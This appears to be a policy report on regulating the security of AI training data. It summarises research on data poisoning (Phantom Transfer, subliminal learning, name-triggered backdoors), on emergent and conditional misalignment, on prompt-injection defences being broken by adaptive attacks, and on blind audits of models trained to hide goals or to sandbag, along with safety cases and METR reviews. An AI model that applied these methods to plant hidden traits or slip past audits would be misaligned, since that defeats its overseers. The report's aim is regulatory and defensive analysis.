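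The best-known rate for the effect, about 20%, is probably too high for general use. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that it came from eight questions that the original researchers picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models and collected over a million answers. They compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with the same models fine-tuned on secure code, to separate the effect of the insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general. One model had to complete a sentence about being betrayed by someone it trusted. The secure version wrote that it would "end the friendship", while the insecure version described confronting the person with a gun.

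GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion weights, showed it in both training runs. Three others showed it in one run. The models usually learned to write insecure code before they became hostile, so stopping training early often prevented the problem. In five of the seven affected runs, the researchers could avoid it and still keep at least 90% of the skill they were teaching. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of overtraining. But a developer can only choose a safe stopping point by testing for hostility during training, so it has to know about the risk.

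This can happen without anyone attacking a company. The clinic's contractor might employ careless writers whose medical answers are wrong. Schreiber and Goldstein also found broad changes after medical fine-tuning, and early stopping prevented the resulting untruthfulness in 67% of cases, which is less reassuring for the clinic than the result for code.

When no attacker is involved, careless answers are not data poisoning under ETSI's definition, and the AI Act's duty to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties does not cover them. Other provisions may apply, including the AI Act's duty on errors and faults and ETSI's duty on system failures. The Article 9 duty to identify foreseeable risks may also apply, since a provider would struggle to argue after 2025 that this risk was unknown. A process requirement can therefore cover a new danger once someone publishes it, even if the danger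 is not an attack.

The clinic's example of a property requirement would fail here, because careless writers did not plant anything. A requirement that the model not acquire harmful behaviour from the dataset, whatever the cause, would cover both carelessness and sabotage. Sanitisation might also help, because ETSI's definition includes removing errors. A company that had a pharmacist check the answers would remove the cause without knowing about emergent misalignment.

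Testers who ask ordinary open-ended questions have a good chance of noticing hostile answers, but this is harder if the developer has tried to repair the model. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. The model then gave almost no hostile answers in the standard test. The rate was about ten times higher when a coding instruction preceded the questions, though still only 0.41%. The repair had mostly worked, but a short test under ordinary conditions would have missed the hostile answers that remained.

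### Phantom Transfer

Subliminal learning between unrelated models had looked unlikely, and developers would have little reason to buy lists of numbers as training data. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) removed both obstacles in *Phantom Transfer*, which they first released in February 2026 and have since revised.

The researchers started with Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 everyday instructions. They told a teacher model, either Google's Gemma-3-12B or OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to answer as briefly as possible and to love a particular target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom). They deleted answers that matched any of about 100 search patterns for the target. A language model then rated each remaining answer three times for favourable sentiment, and the researchers dropped any that scored above zero even once. The result looked like a dataset for teaching a model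 to be concise. For example, when asked to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, the teacher wrote "59°".

The researchers fine-tuned four students on these datasets: GPT-4.1, the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. They then asked each student 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, leader or country. Students trained on Gemma-3's answers named the target 51% of the time on average across 16 combinations of student and target, compared with less than 1% for students trained on clean answers. Gemma-3's answers changed students from other developers, so a rule that only prohibited training on a sibling model's answers would not stop this attack.

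The attack's strength varied widely, with rates from 0% to 96% when GPT-4.1 was the teacher. Answers favouring Catholicism produced a rate of 96% in GPT-4.1, 40% in OLMo-2, 20% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 10% in Gemma-3. Answers favouring Stalin never produced more than 2%, perhaps because GPT-4.1 would not adopt that persona. An attacker could not be sure in advance what a dataset would do. In a separate test with 30 public figures, the attack worked for a larger share of them in the largest of three Gemma models than in the two smaller ones, so greater size gave no protection.

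Draganov and colleagues tried 11 data-level defences, including a baseline that removed a random tenth of the examples. They tested six defences on all four students, using the datasets written by Gemma-3.

| Defence applied before training | Average rate of naming the target |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Remove 10% of examples at random | 56% |
| Remove examples with unusually frequent words | 52% |
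| The same, calibrated on a matching clean dataset | 53% |
| Language model looks for suspicious themes | 53% |
| Language model receives a full description of the attack and its target | 48% |
| Another language model paraphrases every answer | 36% |

Random deletion cannot plausibly strengthen an attack, so gaps of a few percentage points are probably noise. Only paraphrasing made a clear difference, and even then more than a third of answers named the target.

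The researchers tried the other five defences only on GPT-4.1 Mini. Four look for unusual patterns in a model's internal representations of the examples, and these left rates between 30% and 82%. The fifth was a classifier the researchers trained on real poisoned answers for the same four targets, an advantage no ordinary company would have. It stopped the attack for Stalin but left rates of 34% to 56% for the other three.

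The word-frequency filter and the language model both found every example of an older backdoor that used the made-up word "BadMagick". Yet even with a full description of Phantom Transfer, the language model flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers. This is partly because the researchers had already used a similar model to discard any answer that looked suspicious, which left little for the second model to detect. That filtering makes Phantom Transfer an adaptive attack against this defence. Any capable attacker could do the same, which fits the theory's prediction that defences tuned to familiar attacks will do worse against an opponent who knows them.

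Cleaning data can even backfire. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026), researchers attacked models that predict how a robot's surroundings will respond to its actions. The attack did more damage after the defender applied a data-cleaning method called TRIM. The researchers conjecture that the poisoned examples caused TRIM to discard clean ones.

Audits of the finished model sometimes caught Phantom Transfer. The auditors questioned students trained on the Reagan dataset, asking, for example, what they were loyal to, and a second model judged whether something was wrong. It found a problem in all ten audits of each student and in 30% of audits of a clean model. These audits gave a useful warning that something was wrong, but they often didn't show what it was. The judge's explanations mentioned Reagan in 40% of audits of GPT-4.1, 30% for Gemma-3 and none for the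 other two students. An automated auditing tool called Petri barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one.

A backdoor version, which made students favour Catholicism mainly when a request mentioned Reagan, was harder to catch. Direct questions raised suspicion in 80% of audits for Gemma-3, but in only 20% for GPT-4.1, 10% for GPT-4.1 Mini and none for OLMo-2. The rate for the clean model was 10%. None of the judge's explanations mentioned Reagan or Catholicism.

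An important limitation of the attack is how much poisoned data it uses. Draganov and colleagues poison every example in their datasets unless they say otherwise, and half the examples in the backdoor version. An outsider who plants a few web pages cannot poison that much of a dataset. *AI Integrity* (2026) notes that some data for the later stages of training are public, so certain attacks on those stages need no internal access. But contributing to a dataset is much easier than writing all of it. The realistic attacker is a supplier, such as the clinic's contractor, who could use a model to write all 20,000 pairs and secretly instruct it to favour one manufacturer's drugs.

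Draganov and colleagues also did not test whether human reviewers would spot a pattern. They studied short answers and mostly mild preferences, so the results don't show that an attacker could plant dangerous medical advice in the same way.

A rule against data poisoning covers the 20,000 pairs, because the contractor's secret instruction gives them a malicious purpose. The main difficulty is proving this, since the evidence lies outside the dataset. The hash and the source record would be in order, and every answer might be correct. An inspector may be unable to prove poisoning from the pairs alone, and would need the instructions given to the teacher.

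### The attacks against the wording

The answers differ more between deliberate and accidental cases than between old and new techniques.

| Case | In a named class? | Would the usual controls stop it? | Would it breach a property requirement? | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 poisoned documents | Yes, data poisoning | A filter might catch gibberish; records help afterwards | Yes | Only if someone uses the trigger |
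| Subliminal learning, deliberate | Yes, if purpose makes data "malicious" | Filters fail; a record of the teacher model might help | Yes | Only if a test covers the trait |
| Subliminal learning, accidental | No | As above | Only if the property does not require an attacker | Only if a test covers the trait |
| Emergent misalignment | No | Partly, if checks remove flawed examples | Only if the property does not require an attacker | Often, but less so after retraining |
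| Phantom Transfer | Yes, if purpose makes data "malicious" | No; paraphrasing only weakens it | Yes | Sometimes, and rarely with a backdoor |

A closed list of techniques from early 2025 would have missed subliminal learning and Phantom Transfer. The broader term "data poisoning" covers the deliberate versions of both, as the theory of regulation predicts for rules that name classes. But the controls have not kept up, so a developer could name the attack correctly in its threat model, run every filter the standard suggests, and still train on poisoned data.

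A property requirement is not always broader than a list of attacks, either. Article 15(5) and the clinic's example both assume an attacker, so they miss accidental cases, as a list would. A drafter could close this gap by removing the attacker from the requirement and making the developer responsible for any harmful behaviour that the model learned from its data. Inspectors would then not have to prove intent, which the Phantom Transfer datasets make very difficult. But developers would also be liable for effects that researchers have not yet discovered, and "harmful" would need a definition that two inspectors could apply in the same way.

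### Number, percentage and the effect of clean data

A regulator might set a numerical limit on poisoned data, but experimental results differ on whether the limit should apply to the number of poisoned items or their percentage. Souly and colleagues found that the number matters and the percentage hardly does. Draganov and colleagues found the opposite for Phantom Transfer. In one of their tests, 2,000 poisoned answers mixed with 3,000 clean ones had the same effect as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. Both datasets were 40% poisoned.

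The evidence for percentages is narrower. It comes from one target, Catholicism, and one student, Gemma-3, with datasets of only two sizes, whereas Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data by a factor of more than 20 in pre-training and 100 in fine-tuning. The kind of request also mattered, which neither a count nor a percentage captures. A dataset of 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended requests, such as telling a story, made the student name Catholicism more than half the time. The same number of poisoned answers to more closed requests made it do so less than 20% of the time.

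Both findings could still be right, because the attacks train the model to do different things. Souly and colleagues' poison links a behaviour to a trigger that clean documents almost never contain, so adding clean documents does little to weaken the link. The basic version of Phantom Transfer has no trigger and is meant to change the model's preferences everywhere, so every clean answer counteracts it. The stage of training can't explain the disagreement, since Souly and colleagues got the same result in fine-tuning. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of poison under identical conditions, so this explanation is still a conjecture.

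Clarke and colleagues found a third pattern in November 2026: adding clean data made the poison stronger. They had a teacher that always answered in German write 5,000 number lists for a user named Michael. A student trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the student answered in German to 72% of requests that mentioned Michael, but never did so for other names. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not reproduce the effect.

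With the dataset fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was 0% when no lists were poisoned, 59% when 30% were, and 0% when all were. A rule that treated a higher poisoned percentage as a greater danger would wrongly rank the fully poisoned dataset as more dangerous than the one that was 30% poisoned.

The explanation that Clarke and colleagues propose is that the poisoned lists always combine two features, the number task and the name Michael. The student can't tell which of them goes with German, and it mostly attributes the trait to the task. Clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the likelier cause. They express this in a simple statistical model, where *L* is the share of the teacher's trait that the student shows when the trigger is present:

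$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n_c$ the number of clean ones. *q* ranges from 0, if the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, if they match except for the trigger and the trait. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an *L* of about 3%. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises *L* to 76%, but adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3%.

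The experiments are broadly consistent with this. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. They found similar effects with old-fashioned bird names, with examples of cheating on tests, and in a small network that reads handwritten digits. But the formula does not explain why one model learned the German habit from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. The language models were also small, and Clarke and colleagues have not tested pre-training.

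Any threshold would have to work for all three patterns. A rule that allowed up to 0.1% of training tokens to be poisoned would permit about 155,000 poisoned documents for Souly and colleagues' largest model, roughly 620 times the number that sufficed. A limit of 200 items would be below the number that sufficed in that experiment, but it could still be too high for another behaviour or training stage. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which only 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples gave a model a negative attitude to chosen words.

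A rule that let developers dilute suspect data below a set percentage would be worse. Dilution would weaken the basic version of Phantom Transfer, do almost nothing against the 250 documents, and could activate the kind of poison that Clarke and colleagues studied. The clinic might receive 5,000 pairs from one contractor and 15,000 from another. Each file could pass every test when the company trained a model on it alone, yet the two together could create a backdoor.

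An inspector can't count poisoned examples that no filter can identify, so an enforceable limit has to apply to something visible in the records, such as how many examples come from one supplier or from unverified sources. Such a limit would be a prescribed control rather than a measure of poisoning.

A rule that requires an outcome does not have to set a fixed limit on the data, but whoever designs its test faces the same choices. If an inspector plants triggers in a copy of the clinic's dataset, the result may depend on how many are planted, their share of the data, and how closely the clean pairs resemble the poisoned ones. A useful test would therefore train on the complete mixture that the company intends to use and measure the attack success rate at several amounts of poison, because a defence that looks excellent at one amount could look worthless at another.

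## How well tests and audits detect failure

An inspector can mistakenly pass a system that somebody has tampered with or fail one that is sound, and how often each mistake happens depends on the method. When rules list attacks, an inspector can test a system by running those attacks. Rules that state a property need a broader search, such as an audit or a safety case, because nobody can run every attack that the property covers.

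### Tests from a catalogue

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), a technical report that gives testers non-binding guidance, has separate entries for 19 attack algorithms. Some require full knowledge of the model and others require none. For example, the fast gradient sign method uses full knowledge of the model to shift every pixel of an image slightly in the direction that increases the model's error.

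Tests like these are cheap because the algorithms are public and free software can run many of them. They are also repeatable, so if two companies' classifiers do the same task, an inspector can run the same attack on both with the same settings and compare the scores. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, ranks models this way.

A common set of attacks can correct companies' own results. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes how Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks into a standard set and retested more than 50 defended models. All but one proved less robust than their developers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. A rule that names the attacks and their settings prevents a company from choosing an easy test.

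However, passing an ETSI test case means only that the tester detected no vulnerability. All 19 algorithms attack a finished model through its inputs, and the newest dates from 2020. ETSI acknowledges that security testing should also cover training data, but none of the algorithms tampers with it. The clinic's chatbot could therefore withstand all 19 even if it had been trained on poisoned pairs.

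Testers also have to decide when they have done enough. ETSI describes a measure called neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that the tests have activated. High coverage may be only weak evidence of resistance to attack. ETSI's reference list includes a 2019 paper called *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*.

### Attackers who know the defence

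Researchers have repeatedly broken defences that had passed their developers' tests. According to Talluri, Athalye and colleagues (2018) broke seven defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) cites that work and a 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues as part of a pattern in which variants of simple, well-known attacks regularly defeat published defences. It describes a similar trend for defences against poisoning and backdoors.

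Nasr and colleagues examined 12 recent defences for language models, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Developers usually test their defences against a fixed set of known attacks, or a general-purpose attack program run with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

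Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are defences that help a model keep the user's request separate from untrusted text. Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. An online competition with over 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. Under a rule that capped the attack success rate at 5%, these defences could have passed the fixed test and failed the adaptive one.

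These rates describe determined attackers rather than typical ones, and they may not apply to attacks on the training pipeline. Someone who attacks a chatbot through its inputs sees each response immediately and can try again. A contractor who poisons the clinic's data may have only one chance to deliver it and never learn what the company's filter removed. But the contractor could rehearse against any publicly available filter, much as Phantom Transfer screened its own data before testing the defences.

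A successful attack in an adaptive test proves that the defence has a weakness, but a failed attack may mean only that the testers lacked skill or time. Two competent teams could therefore reach different verdicts on the same system, which makes a threshold hard to enforce fairly. Skilled testers are also scarce. *The Attacker Moves Second* had co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which are among the companies a regulator would have to inspect.

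AI agents could make adaptive testing less work. Talluri describes a 2025 benchmark in which agents tried to break defences for image classifiers. One agent broke 75% of the defences when researchers had rewritten them as simplified exercises, but only 13% in the original research code. Models have become much better at programming since then, so the 13% figure is probably out of date.

### Kinds of attack that appear later

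Even an adaptive test usually starts from kinds of attack that the testers know. MultiRobustBench (2023) tested 16 image models against nine kinds of attack, at 20 strengths each, to see how protection against one kind carries over to others. According to Talluri, the models did worse than random guessing when each was scored on its worst result. Talluri's own tests of ten leading image models found an average gap of 23.5 percentage points between a model's average and worst scores. A regulator that averaged a company's results across a catalogue of attacks would miss this weakness, so a rule should set the threshold for the worst result.

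In the position paper *Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024), Dai, Xiang and colleagues argue that developers should plan to adapt their defences to new kinds of attack as people discover them, as well as resist the known ones. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model defended against existing attacks. A research group later publishes a new kind of attack that works against the model, and the company has to update the model quickly without losing its protection against the older attacks.

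A regulator could also measure the time between the publication of an attack and the company's first working defence, during which anyone can use the attack. A rule could limit that time and require the company to repeat the old tests after each update. Like the patching deadlines for pipeline operators, the limit would be difficult to meet when no remedy exists. It would also be harder to meet for poisoning than for attacks on inputs, because the company may have to find the bad data and retrain the model. Attackers may also have used the technique long before it was published.

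The tests also need updating. Tamponi and colleagues propose a "dynamic repository" of benchmarks and good practices for each area of use, to which providers could contribute new methods. This would avoid relying on a catalogue whose newest attack is several years old. But companies could tune their defences to a public repository, as Coglianese's account of teaching to the test predicts. A regulator could keep some tests secret to prevent this, though companies would then know less in advance about which attacks their systems must withstand.

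### Audits for hidden behaviour

An auditor who checks a property looks for anything that violates it, without knowing which attack to expect. Researchers can measure how well this works by planting a behaviour in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

Marks and colleagues (2025) tested blind audits on a model that they had trained to exploit errors in reward models, the automated scorers used in feedback training, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective. The result shows that a blind audit can work, but four teams are too few to establish a success rate. If each team had the same chance of success, the 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 19% to 99%. All four teams also examined the same model. In another experiment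 by Taylor and colleagues (2025), auditors who could only query the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

Experiments with human auditors are hard to repeat, because people who have learned a model's hidden behaviour cannot search for it again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator. They fine-tuned 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. In another, the model hides messages in its output when the context suggests that it is generating training data.

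The researchers trained each behaviour into models in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using either examples of evasive answers or a stronger method that also penalised confessions.

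The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The researchers gave it ordinary chat access and, in most configurations, one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. They ran each of 13 configurations 16 times on every audited model, for a total of 11,648 investigations, which would be impractical with human auditors.

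| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Reports from the auditing tool Petri | 30.9% |
| A second AI writes openings that the model must continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
| A second AI sets up prompts that make the model write a user's message | 53.2% |
| A second AI writes plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

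These averages combine very different results for different models. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. For models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, the average across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The clinic's question-and-answer pairs are more like the conversations than the documents, so an inspector should not assume the clinic's case would be easy.

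Five tools that use access to a model's internal workings raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four points on models with the stronger training against confession. Extra evidence sometimes distracted the investigator. With ordinary chat, the investigator found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but in only 37 when it could read Petri's reports.

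The right tool could still make a large difference. One set of models gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback but treated everyone else normally, which is similar to a backdoor triggered by the user's employer. The investigator rarely found this by chatting, and none of the internal tools helped. When the investigator could make a model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, both of which had the weaker training against confession.

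An inspector would face a harder task in some respects. A judge that knew the answer checked the investigator's ten guesses, and a real inspector would have no such judge. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrowly planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely. But a more capable investigator might do better, and an inspector with legal powers could demand the training data, which none of the 13 configurations included.

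### What a clean audit is worth

A detection rate alone does not show how much an audit should reassure anyone. Let *r* be the share of models that have a hidden fault, *d* the chance that an audit detects a fault, and *f* the chance that it wrongly raises an alarm about a sound model. After an audit that finds nothing, the chance that the model is faulty is:

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{no alarm}) = \frac{r(1-d)}{r(1-d) + (1-r)(1-f)}$$

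Suppose that 5% of models are faulty and that audits wrongly flag 10% of sound models. At the best detection rate in *AuditBench*, 86.6%, a clean audit reduces the chance that a model is faulty from 5% to 0.8%. At the 22.2% average for the hardest models, it reduces the chance only to 4.4%. The clean report would look the same in both cases, so the inspector would not know which rate applied.

Even with the higher detection rate, about two thirds of alarms would be false, because sound models greatly outnumber faulty ones. Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour, so its success rates do not measure how often an investigator would wrongly flag a sound model. In the Phantom Transfer audits, the false alarm rate was 10% or 30%, depending on the test. A regulator that penalised companies after a single alarm would punish many whose models were sound.

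### How a safety case works

A safety case combines evidence from several sources into one argument. It starts with a claim about a particular system and use, such as "the contractor's data will not make the chatbot recommend a dangerous dose". This claim is then divided into smaller ones, with an explanation of why they would together be enough to establish it. Each smaller claim needs evidence.

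One of the clinic's smaller claims might be that only vetted staff wrote the pairs, with access logs as evidence. Another might be that a pharmacist would catch a dangerous answer, with evidence from a trial in which someone planted dangerous answers. An inspector can challenge the evidence, for instance by finding a gap in the logs, or the reasoning. For example, if vetted staff used a chatbot to write the answers, the logs could be accurate without supporting the claim.

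Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a similar structure. Its section on misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions, makes eight numbered claims. Claim 3 is that severe, undiscovered misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". Four smaller claims support it, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, how Anthropic trained these particular models, and the results of its alignment assessment.

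Most of that section concerns faults that arise without an attacker, but claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, and stating this openly lets a reviewer dispute it. A catalogue of tests may rest on an unstated assumption that it includes the right attacks.

Several pieces of evidence can justify more confidence than any one of them, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose the clinic's supplier uses two checks, each of which misses 20% of poisoned datasets. If they fail for unrelated reasons, only 4% of poisoned datasets will get past both. But if both look for odd wording and the attacker writes normally, the second check may add nothing. Anthropic says in the report's limitations that "evaluation awareness" may be more common than it believes. This could be a shared weakness, because a model that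 recognises a test could behave well in every assessment and differently in use.

### What outside reviewers found

METR's reviews of several Anthropic risk reports show how a safety case can reach a plausible conclusion with weak support. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It also found minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

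That last piece of evidence is much weaker for backdoors, since ordinary users may never type the trigger.

METR's researchers reached a similar verdict on the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

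Anyone who argues that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited has to make the case again for each stronger model. The argument is also little help against poisoning, since the clinic's chatbot doesn't need advanced capabilities to recommend the wrong drug.

Reviewers can judge only what a company lets them see. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. For a later assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR had much greater access but could publish less of what it saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.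 METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence missing.

Greater access also led to a more specific disagreement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So experts with the same evidence can disagree about whether a company's models have crossed its own threshold, just as two inspectors could disagree about whether a system is "resilient".

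Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says such evaluators need expertise and independence, and that they should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR falls short because it has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses the social ties. Its published criticisms show that it can disagree with Anthropic, but they don't answer the objection about authority. A regulator with a legal right to inspect would not need the company's permission, but it would still need people who could interpret what they found.

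Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection to outside verification in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may score well on alignment benchmarks only because training taught it to do well on them. If Cotra is right, giving auditors more access will not be enough until companies and researchers agree on what evidence would count. Standard tests could supply some of that evidence even when a rule states a property instead of naming attacks.

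### What each method asks of a regulator

Inspectors would probably spend most of their time on records. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) translate the Act's duties into 66 verification methods. They classify 53 as controls, such as checks on documents and procedures, and only 13 as tests. They do not present the mapping as exhaustive, but this split is consistent with Schnitzer and colleagues' finding that most of the Act's requirements concern processes and documents.

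Buscemi and colleagues list only one method for assessing robustness to attacks, red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. The evaluator examines whether someone conducts adversarial testing to uncover vulnerabilities. A company could meet that description with a fixed set of old attacks or with a skilled team that adapts its attacks, and the evaluator would need to know which it used. For the origin of data, the methods include checking that the company logs changes and tracks versions of each dataset. None of the 13 tests is designed specifically to detect poisoned examples.

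The ratings below are rough judgements based on the evidence above, since no study has compared all the methods on the same systems.

| Method | Cost | Repeatability | How it can falsely reassure | Skill the regulator needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking records | Low | High | Accurate records of poisoned data | Ordinary auditing, with some knowledge of AI |
| Tests from a catalogue | Low | High | The real attack is not in the catalogue | Running standard software and checking the settings |
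| Adaptive tests | High | Low | The testers are weaker than the attacker | Expertise in designing attacks |
| Audits by AI investigators | Moderate | Fairly high | The investigator never thinks of the right explanation | Choosing tools and following up suspicions |
| Audits by human teams | High | Low | The team lacks time, access or the right idea | Broad research expertise |
| Safety case with outside review | High | Low | Several pieces of evidence share a flaw | Broad expertise, access and independence |

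Cost matters most for small companies. The supplier of the clinic's chatbot could afford a catalogue of tests but not a team like the one that broke the 12 defences. A regulator could require the catalogue tests from every company and reserve adaptive tests and full audits for systems that could do serious harm, or for a random sample. Random selection would give every company some reason to prepare for more than the catalogue.

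A regulator could also test its auditors, using the approach in *AuditBench*. It could plant harmless behaviours in some copies of a model, leave other copies untouched, and ask auditors to examine them all without saying which were which. The results would show how often each auditor missed a planted behaviour or raised a false alarm. Both rates are needed to interpret a clean report. The regulator would have to change the planted behaviours regularly and include some that earlier audits missed. Otherwise auditors could learn to pass their own test, as companies do.

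## How long rules take to catch up, and what incidents show

The lag between an attack and a rule is easy to measure, but it depends on which document counts as the rule. A new technique usually appears first in a research paper. It may then be added to catalogues of attacks, such as NIST's taxonomy, MITRE ATLAS (a database of attacks on AI systems kept by a US non-profit) and the lists published by OWASP, a non-profit for software security. Government agencies may then write guidance, and legislators may pass a law.

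### Four attacks and their dates

Two of the attacks below date from February 2023, when Carlini and colleagues showed how to poison datasets collected from the web, and Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page or document that a model later reads. Indirect prompt injection targets a running system rather than the training pipeline, but it is a useful comparison because it dates from the same month. A malicious model file runs hidden code when someone loads it. Subliminal learning dates from July 2025.

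A dash means that the date is unconfirmed, not that the document leaves the attack out.

| Attack | First paper | NIST taxonomy | ATLAS and OWASP | Government guidance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning of web-scale datasets | February 2023 | January 2024, as data poisoning | OWASP August 2023, as training data poisoning; ATLAS — | May 2025, by technique | AI Act, July 2024, as data poisoning |
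| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | January 2024 | OWASP August 2023; ATLAS — | January 2024 (the NIST taxonomy itself) | US defence act, December 2025, as prompt injection |
| Malicious model files | — | — | — | — | US defence act, December 2025, as model serialization attacks |
| Subliminal learning | July 2025 | Too late for the 2025 edition | — | — | — |

OWASP took about five months to list the two attacks from February 2023, and NIST took 11 months to list them in its taxonomy. NIST calls that edition "E2023" but published it on 4 January 2024, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *EU AI Act, US NIST Target Cyberattacks on AI Systems* (2024). NIST published the next edition in March 2025, four months before the paper on subliminal learning came out.

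The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law's timetable. The proposal's cybersecurity article already named data poisoning, nearly two years before Carlini and colleagues published their poisoning technique. But the duty in that article will not bind the first high-risk systems until December 2027, 58 months after the paper.

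A fixed list of techniques could not have achieved the first figure, because nobody can name a technique before it exists. Naming the class did not improve the second figure.

The table probably makes catalogues look faster than they are. Three of its four attacks are famous or named in a law, and a technique that no catalogue ever listed would have no delay to measure.

### Named in the guidance, with advice that aged

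The US guidance on AI data security came out on 22 May 2025, according to a notice from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency (*New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025). The guidance cites the 2023 paper, which appeared 27 months earlier, and names both techniques from it.

In split-view poisoning, an attacker buys expired domains that a dataset still points to. The NSA and its partner agencies say that enough domains to poison a dataset usually cost about $1,000, and as little as $60 for one image dataset. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia just before it saves the copy that developers download. This can work because Wikipedia saves its copies on a known schedule and moderators may not reverse the edit in time. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

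The guidance recommends defences for each technique. Against split-view poisoning, whoever compiles the dataset should publish a hash of every item, and whoever downloads it should discard any item whose hash has changed. Against frontrunning, a site can save its pages in random order, or freeze edits long enough to review them. Neither defence works for pages that a developer crawls itself, because there is no trusted earlier copy to compare them with. For such pages, the agencies suggest trusting only information that appears on many different sites, and they call it impractical for now to prescribe precise filtering methods.

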